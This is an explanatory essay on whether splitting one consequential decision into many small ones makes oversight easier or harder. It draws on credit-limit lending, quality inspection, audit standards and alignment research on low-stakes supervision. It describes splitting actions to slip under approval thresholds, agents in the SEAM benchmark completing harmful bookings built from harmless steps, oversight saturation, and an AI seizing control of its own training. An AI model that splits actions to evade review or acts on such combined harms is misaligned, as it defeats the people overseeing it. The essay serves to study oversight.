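# Does splitting AI decisions into many small ones make oversight easier or harder?

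## What it means to split a decision

Splitting a decision means replacing one consequential decision with many smaller ones, each made or checked separately. Banks do it when software sets each customer's credit limit. Brokers do it when a program divides one large sale into thousands of small orders, and software companies do it when an AI agent (a model that carries out a task by itself, one action at a time) needs permission for each command. Researchers disagree about how this affects oversight, meaning people's ability to notice that a system is going wrong and to correct or stop it. Some argue that small decisions are easier to oversee because a single mistake does little harm and reviewers can catch it before the harm adds up. Others argue that reviewers who look at one decision at a time can't see the total effect.

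Suppose a lender has a million credit card customers. Every January, a committee of eight sets a credit policy that determines who may borrow more, and how much more. The members read a forecast of total lending and expected losses, debate it, and vote. One year the lender replaces the vote with a model that goes through the accounts one by one and raises, lowers or keeps each limit. The lender now makes a million decisions a year instead of one, and none of them changes a limit by more than $1,000.

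Real lenders work much like this. *Automated Credit Limit Increases and Consumer Welfare* (Bord, Kovacs and Moran, 2026) uses regulatory records covering more than 70% of the American credit card market between 2014 and 2024. About 12% of cards get a higher limit each year, and banks rather than customers initiate 80% of the increases. Increases supply about a third of new available credit. If the invented lender's model raises limits on 12% of its cards each year, by $1,000 each time, it makes 120,000 raises a year and creates $120 million of new credit.

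Some of that credit turns into debt. *Consumption Response to Credit Expansions*, Deniz Aydın's randomized experiment on 45,307 credit lines, found that customers borrowed 11 cents of each extra dollar of credit in the first quarter and 28 cents by the third year. At that rate, each customer whose limit was raised ends up owing $280 more, and together they owe about $34 million more. A reviewer who sees only the $280 will probably find nothing to object to, even though both figures describe the same event.

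### Stakes and the two kinds of review

The stakes of a decision are how much people lose if it turns out wrong and whether they can undo the loss. Mistakenly raising a customer's credit limit by $1,000 has low stakes, because the customer may pay some needless interest and the lender can lower the limit next month. A mistaken credit policy has high stakes, because by the time defaults appear the customers have spent the money. Splitting lowers the stakes of each decision the lender makes, but it does not by itself lower the total stakes of the year's lending.

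Item-level review means checking each small decision on its own. For example, an analyst at the lender opens one account, reads the income and payment history, and asks whether another $1,000 was reasonable. Aggregate review means checking the total effect of many decisions, or the rule that produced them. Here the analyst might add up the new credit, break it down by income or region, or work out which account features lead the model to extend more credit. The old committee did aggregate review as a matter of course because it voted on the total, but once a model makes the decisions, somebody has to set up that review deliberately.

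In the American records, Bord and colleagues report that bank-initiated credit-limit increases are almost twice as common among "revolvers", customers who carry interest-bearing debt from month to month. Carrying a moderate amount of this debt predicts about the same rise in the chance of an increase as 70 extra points of credit score. An analyst who opened one of these files would see a customer with a decent record and a plausible increase. The analyst would have to compare accounts to find that increases go disproportionately to people already in debt.

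### Three ways to split

A lender can split one action into steps. Suppose its rules require a manager's signature on any credit limit increase of more than $1,000, and its model raises a customer's limit from $2,000 to $10,000 in eight steps of $1,000. No manager has to sign. Gradual increases can also be legitimate. Bord and colleagues describe a "low and grow" strategy, in which lenders give riskier borrowers a small limit and raise it as they learn how the borrower behaves. The log could show the same eight increases whether the lender was being cautious or avoiding the signature requirement.

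Many individual choices have replaced the January committee's policy choice. There is still a policy, because the model applies some rule to every account. But the people who trained the model chose that rule, perhaps thinking of it as a technical setting, and the lender no longer has a scheduled time to review whether the rule is a good one.

A decision can be split among several systems. To set a customer's credit limit, for example, a lender might use four programs, each built by a different team: one estimates the customer's income, another predicts default, a third sets the limit, and the last writes the offer. If the income program overstates the earnings of people with irregular pay, the default program works from the inflated figure, and the other three teams can truthfully report that their programs worked as designed.

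A lender could do all of this at once, but it still helps to distinguish the operations because each is missing a different check. The missing check may be adding up one customer's raises, judging the rule, or testing the programs together.

### The case that splitting helps

The optimistic argument is that many small decisions give the lender more evidence about how well it decides. A committee that votes once a year produces one result a year, in economic conditions that never quite repeat, so after two decades the lender still knows little about how good its committee is. If a model makes a million decisions, an analyst can sample them. If 1,000 randomly chosen decisions include 30 bad ones, the lender can estimate that about 3% of all the model's decisions are bad, look for what the 30 have in common, and fix the model. Meanwhile, each bad decision costs a customer a small amount that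 the lender can refund. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has made a related argument about supervising AI systems in settings where no small number of decisions matters much.

The idea is older than AI. In 1959 the political scientist Charles Lindblom defended "muddling through", or making policy by small successive changes. The University of Utah's *"Muddling Through"?*, a set of teaching notes on Lindblom, draws from it the advice to keep future options open, learn from experience, and build in measures of success and points for review. The drawback, according to the notes, is that people who compare only small changes neglect important alternatives and values. For the lender, one such alternative might be to lend less to everybody.

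Sampling estimates the rate of harm well, but it finds few of the people harmed. In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026), reviewers who checked a random 5% of decisions would have found 6% of the harmed candidates, about what chance predicts. Checking the 5% that scored highest on a bias measure calculated separately for each decision would have found 55%. So reviewing individual decisions can be very efficient, provided a single decision shows some sign of the harm that the measure can detect.

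Reversibility also depends on whether people actually reverse a decision when they can. The lender can lower any limit it raised, but in the American records, increases are more than five times as common as decreases. Lowering a limit also does not cancel the $280 the customer has already borrowed.

### The case that it hurts

The pessimistic argument is that a reviewer can approve every item correctly and still miss the harm. *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents for this problem with tasks made up of ordinary office steps on separate screens. In one task, a colleague asks the agent to book a spa session for Mei Lin. One screen gives the hot tub's temperature as 40 °C, and another records that Mei is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. Human annotators who saw single pages flagged 2 of 144 pages from the harmful tasks and 3 of 144 from harmless versions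 of the same tasks, so reviewing one page at a time did not help them tell the two apart.

Although the agents saw all the pages, those running on general-purpose open-weight and flagship models completed the harmful booking in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs. When the user stated the danger in one sentence, the range fell to between 1.1% and 22.0%. The proprietary models from Anthropic and OpenAI stayed at or below 3.6%, though in three of the five configurations this was partly because they left much of the harmless work undone. The result applies most directly to actions split into steps, where the harm comes from how a few facts combine. *SEAM* does not test cases like the lender's $34 million, which was the sum of many similar items.

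Speed makes things worse when the decisions share a fault. Correlated errors are mistakes that tend to occur together because the decisions have a common cause, such as the same model or code. Suppose the lender's model sets each account's limit $500 too high or too low, at random and independently of the others. Over a million accounts, the errors mostly cancel, and the total is typically off by about $500,000. If a software update makes every limit $500 too high, the total is off by $500 million. Real lending decisions also have a common cause. Aydın describes how the bank in the experiment chose customers for automatic increases by using one set of criteria to weigh expected revenue against default risk and then filter out risky customers. A mistake in such criteria affects every customer they cover.

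A shared fault shows up the same way each time, so a sample may reveal it quickly, and one repair fixes every later decision. But someone has to check the sample before the damage is done, and people are slow. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for the point at which agents act too fast for their overseers to keep up. Reviewers then start to trust the output by default, and repeated approval requests wear down their attention until they approve by reflex. Hiring more analysts to open more accounts would not help the lender much if they all end up working this way.

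### Small decisions that nobody would have chosen together

The economist Alfred Kahn gave the pessimistic case its best-known name in a 1966 essay, "The Tyranny of Small Decisions". His example was the passenger railway to Ithaca, New York, which ran in all weather but was slow and uncomfortable. Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) recounts that travellers took the car, bus or plane when they could, the railway lost money, and in May 1959 it ended the service, to the travellers' dismay. Driving was a sensible choice for each trip, but nobody had asked the travellers whether they wanted to keep a railway.

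Kahn argued that if a hundred consumers choose x, and the market responds with a large decision X, those consumers would not necessarily have voted for X. He proposed testing this by asking each resident what they would have pledged each year to keep the trains running, and comparing the answer with what they spent on tickets. If the pledge is larger, the closure was a market failure to the extent of the difference. A similar question for the lender is whether the committee would have voted to add $34 million of card debt, mostly to people who already pay interest.

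The lender differs from Ithaca's travellers in two ways, one that makes oversight easier and one that makes it harder. The lender keeps all its decisions in one database and could total them in an afternoon, while the travellers had no way to add up their choices in advance. But the lender's decisions also come from one model, so a single bad reason can skew them all in the same direction, whereas the travellers had many different reasons for their trips.

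Legal scholar Sylvia Lu argues in *Regulating Algorithmic Harms* (2025) that many harms from algorithms are widespread and intangible, and that they "may seem negligible in isolation but are cumulatively significant". One app that tracks a person's location reveals little, but a data broker who combines records from many apps and websites can reconstruct much of that person's life. Her article suggests why nobody might add up these harms. Lu observes that different staff inside companies supply the data, train the model and design the business around it, and often no manager oversees the harms across the whole project. Trade secrecy and technical complexity keep outsiders from overseeing them. The *Florida Law Review* published the article in January 2026 as *Regulating AI Harms*.

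Lu does a better job of explaining why small harms go unnoticed than of explaining how large they become. Some of the article's examples, such as a fatal crash involving a self-driving car, are serious without being added to other harms. For others, such as the effect of social media on teenagers' mental health, Lu relies partly on correlations, which don't establish the cause.

*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026), a position paper from October, applies the idea of accumulative risk to everyday AI use, chiefly of chatbots. It takes the word "accumulative" from work that includes *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024), which contrasts a sudden AI catastrophe with a long series of smaller disruptions that weaken society until some shock brings it down. The position paper's "Trajectory Neglect Thesis" holds that safety work underestimates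 harms that depend on a history of use, because it concentrates on vivid catastrophes, single outputs and identifiable incidents. On this view, finding no harm in a sample of outputs cannot show that a system is safe for sustained use.

They give three reasons why such harm is hard to see. A gradual change leaves no single event to inspect. Its causes are hard to separate, since loneliness may lead a person to use a chatbot more. And measuring it requires choosing an outcome, a baseline and a duration, which a test of one answer does not. Li and colleagues add that accumulated harm depends on order and feedback as well as the number of small failures, because an earlier answer can change what the user asks next. The lender's decisions have a similar feedback effect, since a customer who borrows against one raise becomes a revolver, and revolvers get more raises.

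The paper also warns against treating repeated use as harmful in itself. Repetition helps people learn, and a change in someone's behaviour may be what they wanted. An investigator who alleges harm has to name a bad outcome and show that the system contributed to it. By that standard, the lender's $34 million is not yet proof of harm, since some borrowers may have used the money to get through a spell of unemployment.

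Bord and colleagues try to separate good borrowing from bad with an economic model in which some consumers struggle with self-control. They find that a British-style rule, which restricts credit limit raises for people in long-term debt, brings large gains to those consumers and does little harm to the others. Requiring each customer's consent to each raise, as Canada does, works less reliably. Consent is item-level review by the customer, while the British restriction changes the rule behind all the decisions. The finding depends on the assumption about self-control, but it is at least one direct comparison of the two approaches.

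### Five questions for any split decision

The arguments on both sides depend on facts that vary from case to case. The five questions below identify those facts, and the answers given are for the invented lender.

1. *What was the unit of review?* The single account. Under the committee it was the whole year's lending.
2. *Did the errors share a cause?* Yes. One model set every limit, so one bad input or badly chosen target could affect all of them.
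3. *Could a reviewer see the harm in a single item?* Sometimes. An analyst with a payslip to hand could spot an inflated income, but no single file would show that the model favours people in debt.
4. *Who saw the total?* Perhaps the finance department, whose accounts record how much the lender lent but may not break it down by who received it.
5. *Could they stop it in time?* Probably not. The model can change a million limits overnight, and missed payments take months to appear.

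## How much checking a decision deserves

Checking takes time and money, so an overseer must choose which decisions to check. Manufacturers face a similar choice with the components they buy, and can test all of them, none of them or a sample. In *Out of the Crisis* (1986), the American statistician W. Edwards Deming gave a rule for choosing. The rule also works for decisions when the chance of error and the resulting loss are known, but it gives very different results for one large decision and for the same decision split into small ones.

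### Deming's rule

SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005), a newsletter on quality control, sets out the reasoning. Suppose that a share p of the parts arriving at a factory are defective, and that inspecting one part costs k₁. If a bad part gets through, the factory has to take the finished product apart and repair it, at a cost of k₂. Whether or not inspection catches the bad part, the factory needs a replacement, which costs k.

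A factory that inspects everything pays k₁ for every part, plus k for the share p that it has to replace, so its average cost per part is k₁ + pk. A factory that inspects nothing pays p(k₂ + k). The replacement cost pk appears in both totals and cancels, so inspection is cheaper when

p × k₂ > k₁

An item is worth checking when the chance of error times the loss from an error (k₂) exceeds the cost of checking (k₁), so the break-even error rate is k₁/k₂. Because all the parts have the same chance of being bad and the same costs, the factory should inspect every part if the error rate is above k₁/k₂ and none if it is below.

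In one of Deming's examples, a television maker tested every integrated circuit it bought, at $0.30 each. Repairing a set with a bad circuit cost $30, so testing would have paid if more than 1% of circuits were bad, but only 0.015% were. The company was wasting almost $0.30 on each circuit, or nearly $18 on each 60-circuit television. In another example, a department store could check a transaction for $0.25, while correcting a mistake later cost $500. The break-even error rate was 0.05% and the actual rate was 0.1%, so the store did best by checking every transaction.

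The rule assumes that the factory is dealing with one kind of part, that it tests the finished product before sending it out, that a bad part always makes the product fail that test while a good part never does, and that the factory can get replacements. The second and third assumptions fit a lender poorly, because it has no final test that catches every bad credit limit before the customer spends the money. Its k₂ therefore has to include harm that nobody repairs.

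The supplier's process must also be stable. SPC for Excel cautions that "no inspection" still means inspecting often enough to know that the error rate has not changed. Lenders need these checks because a single software update can change p overnight.

The costs are hard to measure too. Puntel (1995), in *Sampling Plan for Incoming Material Inspection at Sanden*, reviewed inspection at a maker of car air-conditioning compressors. Puntel warns that analysts can reach completely different answers by counting slightly different costs, and that those without good data may be tempted to overestimate k₂ and so make a habit of inspecting everything. Baudin (2017), in *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, adds that the largest part of k₂ is usually damage to the company's reputation, which is hard to quantify. When decisions are split, analysts are more likely to underestimate k₂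 than overestimate it, because they may leave out what each small decision contributes to a larger problem.

### The most a check can be worth

Decision analysts arrive at a similar limit by asking what information is worth. Ronald Howard gave the idea its standard form in a 1966 paper, *Information Value Theory*. The value of a piece of information is how much better a person can expect to do by learning it before choosing. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* cites Howard for one measure of this value, the most the person should pay for the information.

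Checking a decision is worth at most the expected loss from getting it wrong. *Meeting 11*, a set of lecture notes from Linköping University, states that the expected value of perfect information equals the expected loss of the best action available without it. If a decision has a 1% chance of losing $100, the expected loss is $1, so even a perfect check is worth at most $1. The check is worth at most $0.60 if the reviewer catches only 60% of errors, and nothing if the reviewer would approve the decision whatever the file contained.

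The words "best action" matter in that definition. Suppose a loan has a 1% chance of losing $1 million, for an expected loss of $10,000, and otherwise earns $4,000. Without a check, the lender's best action is to refuse the loan. A perfect check is then worth just under $4,000, because it would let the lender earn $4,000 in the 99% of cases where the loan is safe.

The same arithmetic determines when an automated system should stop and ask for help. *Removable Defects* (2026) uses C. K. Chow's result (1957, 1970) that the best threshold for escalating a case is the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. The paper calls this threshold "an economic quantity, not an engineering constant". A system that asks for help whenever it is less than 95% confident would ask too often about $100 decisions or not often enough about $1 million ones. When a system can use only a restricted set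 of methods, a cutoff on its own confidence is not, in general, the best rule for escalating, so the paper recommends a separate detector.

*Removable Defects* also contains a result that supports keeping decisions large. The evidence needed to detect whether a task is outside a system's scope grows with the logarithm of 1/μ, where μ is the chance of missing the problem. Reducing that chance from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million therefore takes about three times as much evidence, rather than 10,000 times as much. An overseer can make the review of one large decision very reliable with modestly more evidence, whereas the work of reviewing small decisions rises in proportion to their number. The result depends on fresh evidence, because a reviewer gains very little from reading the same misleading file three times.

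### One loan or ten thousand

Suppose the lender has $1 million, which it can lend to one business or split into $100 loans to 10,000 cardholders. Every loan has a 1% chance of being a mistake that loses all the money, and a $20 check always reveals the mistake. A real bank would spend far more than $20 checking a million-dollar loan, but keeping the price the same isolates the effect of splitting.

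| | One loan of $1,000,000 | 10,000 loans of $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without checks | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Cost of checking everything | $20 | $200,000 |
| Break-even error rate | 0.002% | 20% |

The total expected loss is the same in both cases, but under Deming's rule the lender should check only the business loan. That check costs $20 and avoids an expected loss of $10,000, while checking a small loan costs $20 and saves $1 on average.

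Neither answer is a mistake, since it makes no sense to spend $200,000 to prevent $10,000 of losses. But before the split, the lender paid $20 and expected to lose nothing more, whereas afterwards it expects to lose $10,000 and has no reason to review any of the files. Splitting has made review uneconomic without making the lending any safer on average.

Cheaper checks can reverse this. If a program could check a loan for $0.50, checking all 10,000 would cost $5,000 and save up to $10,000. The saving is smaller if the program makes the same mistakes as the lending model, because it would then approve the bad loans it was meant to catch.

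### When errors come together

An average loss of $10,000 a year could mean losing about that much every year, or losing nothing for 99 years and $1 million in the hundredth. To tell these apart, the lender needs to know how far the yearly total is likely to stray from its average.

Let N be the number of decisions, L the loss from each wrong one, and p the chance of an error. Let ρ be the correlation between any two errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if all the decisions are right or wrong together. Each decision's loss has a variance of L²p(1−p). The variance of the total includes N of these terms, plus a covariance of ρL²p(1−p) for each of the N(N−1) ordered pairs of decisions. Adding them up gives

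N·L²·p(1−p)·[1+(N−1)ρ]

The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, measures how far the total typically falls from its average. For the 10,000 small loans, it is about $1,000 if the errors are independent. A correlation of just 0.01 raises it to about $10,000, because the formula multiplies that correlation by 9,999. If all the loans fail together, it reaches about $99,500, the same as for the single million-dollar loan, so splitting does not reduce the lender's risk.

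Even a correlation as small as 0.01 can describe very different risks. One model might make no errors in half of all years and err on 2% of loans in the other half. Its average error rate is 1%, the correlation is about 0.01, and the lender loses either nothing or around $20,000. Another model might err on a steady 1% of loans but have a 1 in 10,000 chance of a bad software update that makes every decision wrong. The correlation is again about 0.01 and the standard deviation is nearly the same, but this lender could lose the whole $1 million. The standard deviation is therefore useful for detecting that errors occur together, but it is a poor guide to the worst possible loss.

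Correlation between errors also changes the value of a check. If errors are independent, a lender who checks one $100 loan learns only about that loan, and the information is worth $1. If the loans are all right or all wrong together, the same $20 check shows whether the lender is about to lose $1 million, and is worth $10,000. The check is worth that much only if the lender makes it before the other loans go out and can stop them.

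The lender should base its review of a shared rule on the total amount at stake, treating a model that makes 10,000 loans of $100 as one decision about $1 million. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model contains a fault that would ruin all the loans. The expected loss from that fault is $1,000, so a review that reliably finds it is worth up to $1,000, even though no single loan would justify spending more than $1. The calculation applies again whenever someone changes the model. It also applies across several models, since different AI models tend to make some of the same mistakes.

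### What a sample can find

Sampling is a middle option between checking everything and checking nothing. NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?* describes its early use on American bullets in the Second World War. Testing every bullet would have left none to ship, but without any testing, bullets could have failed in battle. Inspectors therefore tested a random sample from each batch and used the result to decide what to do with the rest.

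Deming considered this a waste of money. According to Puntel, one of the strongest arguments came from a theorem that Alexander Mood published in 1943. Deming used it to show that the number of bad items in a sample is independent of the number in the rest of the batch. Similarly, ten heads in a row from a coin known to be fair don't change the odds for the next ten tosses. If every part has the same known chance of being bad, independently of the others, then a bad sample is just bad luck, and a factory that sends the batch back returns parts as good as the ones it keeps.

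Puntel replies that critics of sampling usually recommend control charts, which track a process over time, and that these charts rely on samples too. The disagreement largely disappears if the error rate is uncertain. Someone who suspects the coin is weighted does learn something from ten heads. Similarly, a lender unsure whether its model has a fault can treat a bad sample as evidence about the model, and therefore about the loans it hasn't checked. Correlation makes large losses more likely, but it also lets a reviewer learn about many decisions from a few.

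In the example where the model is equally likely to err on none of its loans or on 2% of them, checking 100 loans costs $2,000. If the fault is present, the reviewer has an 87% chance of encountering at least one error. If the lender can then fix the model at little cost before making the other 9,900 loans, the sample saves about $8,600 on average. Checking 100 loans is therefore better than checking none, and far better than spending $200,000 to check them all. Deming's all-or-none answer no longer holds because each check now gives the reviewer information about other loans.

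If a fault affects 1% of items, 299 random checks are enough to give a reviewer a 95% chance of encountering it at least once, however many items there are. Each check has a 99% chance of missing the fault, so n checks all miss it with probability 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% when n reaches 299. Small sets need somewhat fewer checks, about 260 for a set of 1,000.

For oversight, the most attractive feature of small decisions is that the cost of checking a sample doesn't have to grow with the number of decisions. At $20 each, 299 checks cost $5,980, which is a lot to spend on protecting $1 million of loans with an expected loss of $10,000. A lender that makes a million loans of $100 pays the same $5,980, but it has $100 million at stake and an expected loss of $1 million.

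Even when a sample is clean, bad items may remain among those nobody inspected, as the textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* notes. Measuring an error rate also takes more work than discovering that errors exist. In one of the chapter's examples, an inspector with a batch of 500 items wants to accept it 95% of the time if 5% are bad, but only 20% of the time if 15% are bad. This requires a sample of 51. If the inspector instead wants the 20% limit to apply when 8% are bad, the sample grows to 226, nearly half the batch. A lender that wants to notice a modest rise in its model's error rate will need a similar increase in sample size.

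Random sampling is a poor way to catch rare disasters. To have a 95% chance of finding a fault that affects one item in a million, a reviewer must check almost 3 million items. If one of the lender's 10,000 decisions could bankrupt it and the rest are harmless, a random sample of 299 has only a 3% chance of including that decision.

In Baudin's example from the car industry, a factory has received a million parts from a supplier, three of them defective, and a new batch of 1,000 arrives. Without inspection, there is a 99.6% chance that the batch has no defects. If the factory inspects 260 parts and finds them all good, it can be 99.7% sure that the rest are good too. Reaching 99.9% takes 760 inspections, about three-quarters of the batch. Baudin recommends building simple gauges and mistake-proofing devices into production instead, because they apply to every part and add no labour. The lender's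 nearest equivalent is a hard limit, which stops an action outright, such as a block on any credit limit above $50,000. Once the block is in place, applying it to one more account costs almost nothing, so it can satisfy Deming's rule even when the error it prevents is extremely rare.

The figure of 299 also holds only if a reviewer who opens a faulty item will recognise the fault. If the reviewer recognises it only one time in ten, the sample has to be ten times as large, about 2,995 items. If the fault can't be seen by looking at one item at a time, no sample is large enough. The *SEAM* annotators who saw one page at a time were nearly in that position.

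The same sample may still reveal the harm if the analyst compares the files, for example by counting how many of the 299 credit limit increases went to customers already in debt. That would be aggregate review, even though the analyst examined only a small part of the lending.

### How auditors add up small errors

Financial auditors face this problem in every large set of accounts. A company may record millions of transactions a year, and an auditor can examine only some of them. Errors too small to matter on their own may together make the accounts misleading. The profession has developed rules for handling this.

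Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), publishes a national version of the international auditing standards. The FRC's *ISA (UK) 320 (Revised June 2016) (Updated September 2025)* (2025) treats errors as material if, individually or together, they could reasonably influence the economic decisions of people who rely on the accounts. Auditors often turn this into an amount of money by taking a percentage of a figure in the accounts. The standard's example for a profit-making manufacturer is 5% of profit before tax, so a manufacturer with a pre-tax profit of $20 million would have a materiality threshold of $1 million.

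An auditor who looked only for errors of at least $1 million would miss 3,000 errors of $500, which total $1.5 million if they are all in the same direction. The FRC warns that planning an audit around individually material errors overlooks the possibility that smaller ones add up, and leaves no margin for errors the auditor fails to find.

To create that margin, auditors plan their work around a lower amount, called performance materiality. This is meant to reduce aggregation risk, the probability that all the uncorrected and undetected errors together exceed materiality. The manufacturer's auditor might choose $700,000, leaving $300,000 of room. The auditor has no fixed formula for choosing the amount and has to consider the nature of the company and what earlier audits found. The AUASB, Australia's standard-setter, defines both terms in almost the same words.

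How much margin is enough depends on whether the errors are correlated. A margin of $300,000 easily covers 10,000 independent errors of $500, which partly cancel out and typically leave a total of about $50,000. It would not cover the same errors if they were all in the same direction, because they would add up to $5 million.

A companion standard, the FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 450 (Revised June 2016)* (2025), requires auditors to list all the errors they find, apart from those that are "clearly trivial", and ask management to correct them. Auditors must then decide whether the uncorrected errors are material, individually or together. The threshold for "clearly trivial" is much lower than the threshold for materiality. An error is clearly trivial only if it would be inconsequential even when added to others, and if the auditor has any doubt, it goes on the list. So an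 auditor who suspects that a $500 error is one of 3,000 can't leave it out for being small.

If the total on the list approaches materiality during the audit, the auditor has to consider doing more work, because undiscovered errors could push it over that threshold. A trading firm can use a running total in much the same way, though Knight Capital had no working one in 2012 when it made four million unintended trades. The auditor also has to consider where an error came from. If it resulted from a failed internal control, or from a bad assumption that the company used widely, the FRC treats it as evidence that there may be more. The auditor can therefore account for correlated errors without calculating a correlation.

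Auditors extrapolate from samples as well. Suppose an auditor checks 300 of a company's 10,000 invoices and finds that they overstate costs by a total of $4,500. If the sample is representative, the estimate for all the invoices is $150,000. The auditor uses this estimate to judge the total, rather than just the $4,500 found. Errors left over from previous years count too, so a company can't hide a large error by spreading it over ten years' accounts.

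The lender could adopt most of this. It could decide how much bad credit it will tolerate in a year, have its analysts list the bad increases they find, project the total from their samples, and suspend the model if the total came too close to the limit. It would have to run these checks more often than a company audits its annual accounts, because correcting a figure in the accounts is much easier than recovering money a customer has spent.

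Adding up errors also requires a common unit. Money works because $500 of error in one place can be added to $500 in another. Auditors have no such unit for a missing or misleading explanation in the accounts. The FRC acknowledges that these errors can't be summed, but still requires auditors to judge them together. An overseer concerned about lost privacy or unfair treatment will often have to do the same, judging the whole without a figure for it.

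### Sampling by value

Auditors also have to choose which transactions to examine. If they pick invoices at random, a $10 invoice is as likely to come up as a $1 million one. Monetary unit sampling avoids this by drawing dollars instead of invoices. Guidance from the accountancy body ACCA (2011) gives the example of a $50 balance, which contains 50 sampling units. When one of those dollars comes up, the auditor examines the whole item that contains it, so an item's chance of selection rises with its value. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530, Audit Sampling* (2022) has an appendix on value-weighted selection.

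Horgan describes a common way to choose the dollars, a survey method from 1949 that auditors adapted in 1973. The auditor lists the invoices with a running total of their value and divides the grand total into equal intervals. The auditor then picks a random point in the first interval and selects the dollar at that point in every interval. If the invoices total $25 million and the auditor wants 100 selections, each interval is $250,000.

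*Selection* (Derks, 2021) explains that this method always selects any item larger than the interval. An invoice for $300,000 is too large to fit between two selected dollars, so the auditor is certain to examine it. It also has a 20% chance of containing a second selected dollar, which makes the expected number of selections 1.2. If the auditor picks a new random point within each interval instead of using a fixed interval, only items more than twice as large as the interval are certain to be selected.

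Now suppose someone splits the $300,000 invoice into 600 invoices of $500. Each has a 0.2% chance of selection, so the auditor still checks the money 1.2 times on average (600 × 0.002). Under a simpler policy of checking every invoice over $250,000, splitting the invoice would have reduced the number of checks from one to zero.

The split does make selection less certain. If the 600 invoices are next to each other in the list, they cover the same $300,000 stretch and the auditor still selects at least one. If they are scattered at random among the others, the auditor has about a 30% chance of selecting none of them.

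Even when an auditor checks one of these small decisions, it may look innocent. Suppose a company requires a director's approval for any job costing more than $10,000, and a manager avoids this by having a painting contractor send 600 small bills for one large job. The auditor checks a bill for $500. It matches a purchase order, the contractor did the work, the price is normal for a day's painting, and the manager had the authority to approve it. Every statement on the bill is true. If the contractor had billed for ten hours and worked eight, the auditor might have caught it by comparing the bill with a timesheet. To discover that the manager avoided the director's approval, the auditor has to find the other bills for the job and compare their total with the $10,000 limit.

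## Alignment research: training and supervising AI in small pieces

The strongest argument for splitting decisions comes from alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. It relies on developers' ability to retrain a model when they find a bad decision, which means adjusting it with new examples so that it makes fewer decisions like that one. Retraining goes further than correcting a single mistake, as when an auditor asks a company to correct a bad payment.

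### The low-stakes setting

In 2021 Paul Christiano proposed that alignment researchers start with an easier version of their problem, in which no single decision or small group of decisions matters much. In this low-stakes setting, people care only about a system's average behavior over a period much longer than they need to collect new data and retrain it. Many decisions together can still do great harm. The definition excludes only systems that could do something irreversible, such as seizing control of their own training, before anyone has time to respond.

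Assuming that each mistake is small removes one of the hardest parts of the problem, which is predicting the difficult cases a model will face. Models often do badly under distributional shift, meaning in situations that differ from their training data. For example, a credit model trained on boom years may misjudge borrowers in a recession. If one mistake could be disastrous, the developer has to foresee the recession and prepare the model for it. When each mistake is small, the developer can instead let the model make some in the first weeks of the recession, score those decisions, and retrain the model on them.

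In plain form, the limit on the damage is

harm before correction ≤ decisions per day × worst loss per decision × days to notice and retrain

If a system makes a million decisions a day, none of which can lose more than $1, and its developer needs three days to notice a fault and retrain it, the loss is at most $3 million. A large company could survive that, and the next version of the model would be better.

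| | Decisions per day | Worst loss each | Days to correct | Most that can be lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 1 million | $1 | 3 | $3 million |
| 100 times as fast | 100 million | $1 | 3 | $300 million |
| Fault takes 90 days to notice | 1 million | $1 | 90 | $90 million |
| Both changes | 100 million | $1 | 90 | $9 billion |

Each decision in the last row is as small as in the first, but few companies could survive losing $9 billion. The hypothetical lender may not learn of a mistake for months, which puts it uncomfortably close to the last row.

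The formula also shows that splitting a decision into smaller ones helps only if there is a chance to stop partway. If a company replaces one $1 million decision with a million $1 decisions and makes them all in the same second, it can still lose $1 million. If it spreads them evenly over a day and can stop the system within an hour, it can lose only about $42,000.

Christiano's formal version compares the system with an aligned one, which does what people want. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, restate it. Let L be the most that one round of decisions can lose, k the number of rounds before retraining takes effect, and T the total number of rounds. The goal is that the system's total shortfall should grow no faster than

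L × k × √T

If each day is a round, the original system has an L of $1 million and a k of 3. If we ignore a constant that the formula does not specify, the shortfall is about $57 million out of a possible $365 million after one year, and about $115 million out of $1.46 billion after four years. Running the system four times as long only doubles the shortfall, so the average daily shortfall halves.

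Mathematicians can prove a limit of this kind for "convex" problems, in which training can't get stuck on a poor solution. Training a neural network is not a convex problem, but Christiano expected it to behave similarly in practice. He argued that if training struggles to find the best model, this should hold back aligned and misaligned models about equally. A commenter objected that the comparison should be with whatever people would otherwise use. If the best model training can find is worse than the lender's old committee, the lender gains little from knowing that its own model is nearly as good as that best one.

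### What retraining leaves unsolved

Retraining moves a model towards whatever its developers measure. Christiano's argument assumes that developers can score each decision by all its effects, including later ones, on everything people care about. Nobody can calculate that score, and Christiano chose the low-stakes setting to isolate the problem of finding a good substitute.

Suppose the lender scores each credit increase by the interest it earns minus the losses from default, and retrains the model every month. The model keeps getting better at finding customers who carry debt, and the $34 million of new card debt grows. The harm continues even though no single decision matters much and retraining works as intended. To correct it, the lender would need to subtract each increase's contribution to the total harm from its score, so somebody would have to measure the total first.

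Christiano, who made the best argument for small decisions, also recognised that they could add up to harm. He said that even if safeguards forced any big change to happen in tiny steps over thousands of days, an AI system could still make things steadily worse if people didn't understand the steps. He told Filan, who hosts the AI podcast *AXRP*, that if alignment fails, the most likely outcome is that "the world will gradually drift off the rails" while people understand less and less of what is going on.

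A reviewer for the *Alignment Newsletter* liked that the proposal makes an assumption about the situation in which people use the AI, rather than about the AI itself. It is harder to cheat with such an assumption than with, say, the assumption that the system is already trying to do the right thing. Another commenter pointed out that although the model can adapt gradually to new kinds of cases, its developers still need to know how to score them. They also wondered whether assuming low stakes might favour training methods that raise the stakes in practice. Christiano had already answered a similar worry by saying that the assumption doesn't cover a method that itself creates high stakes.

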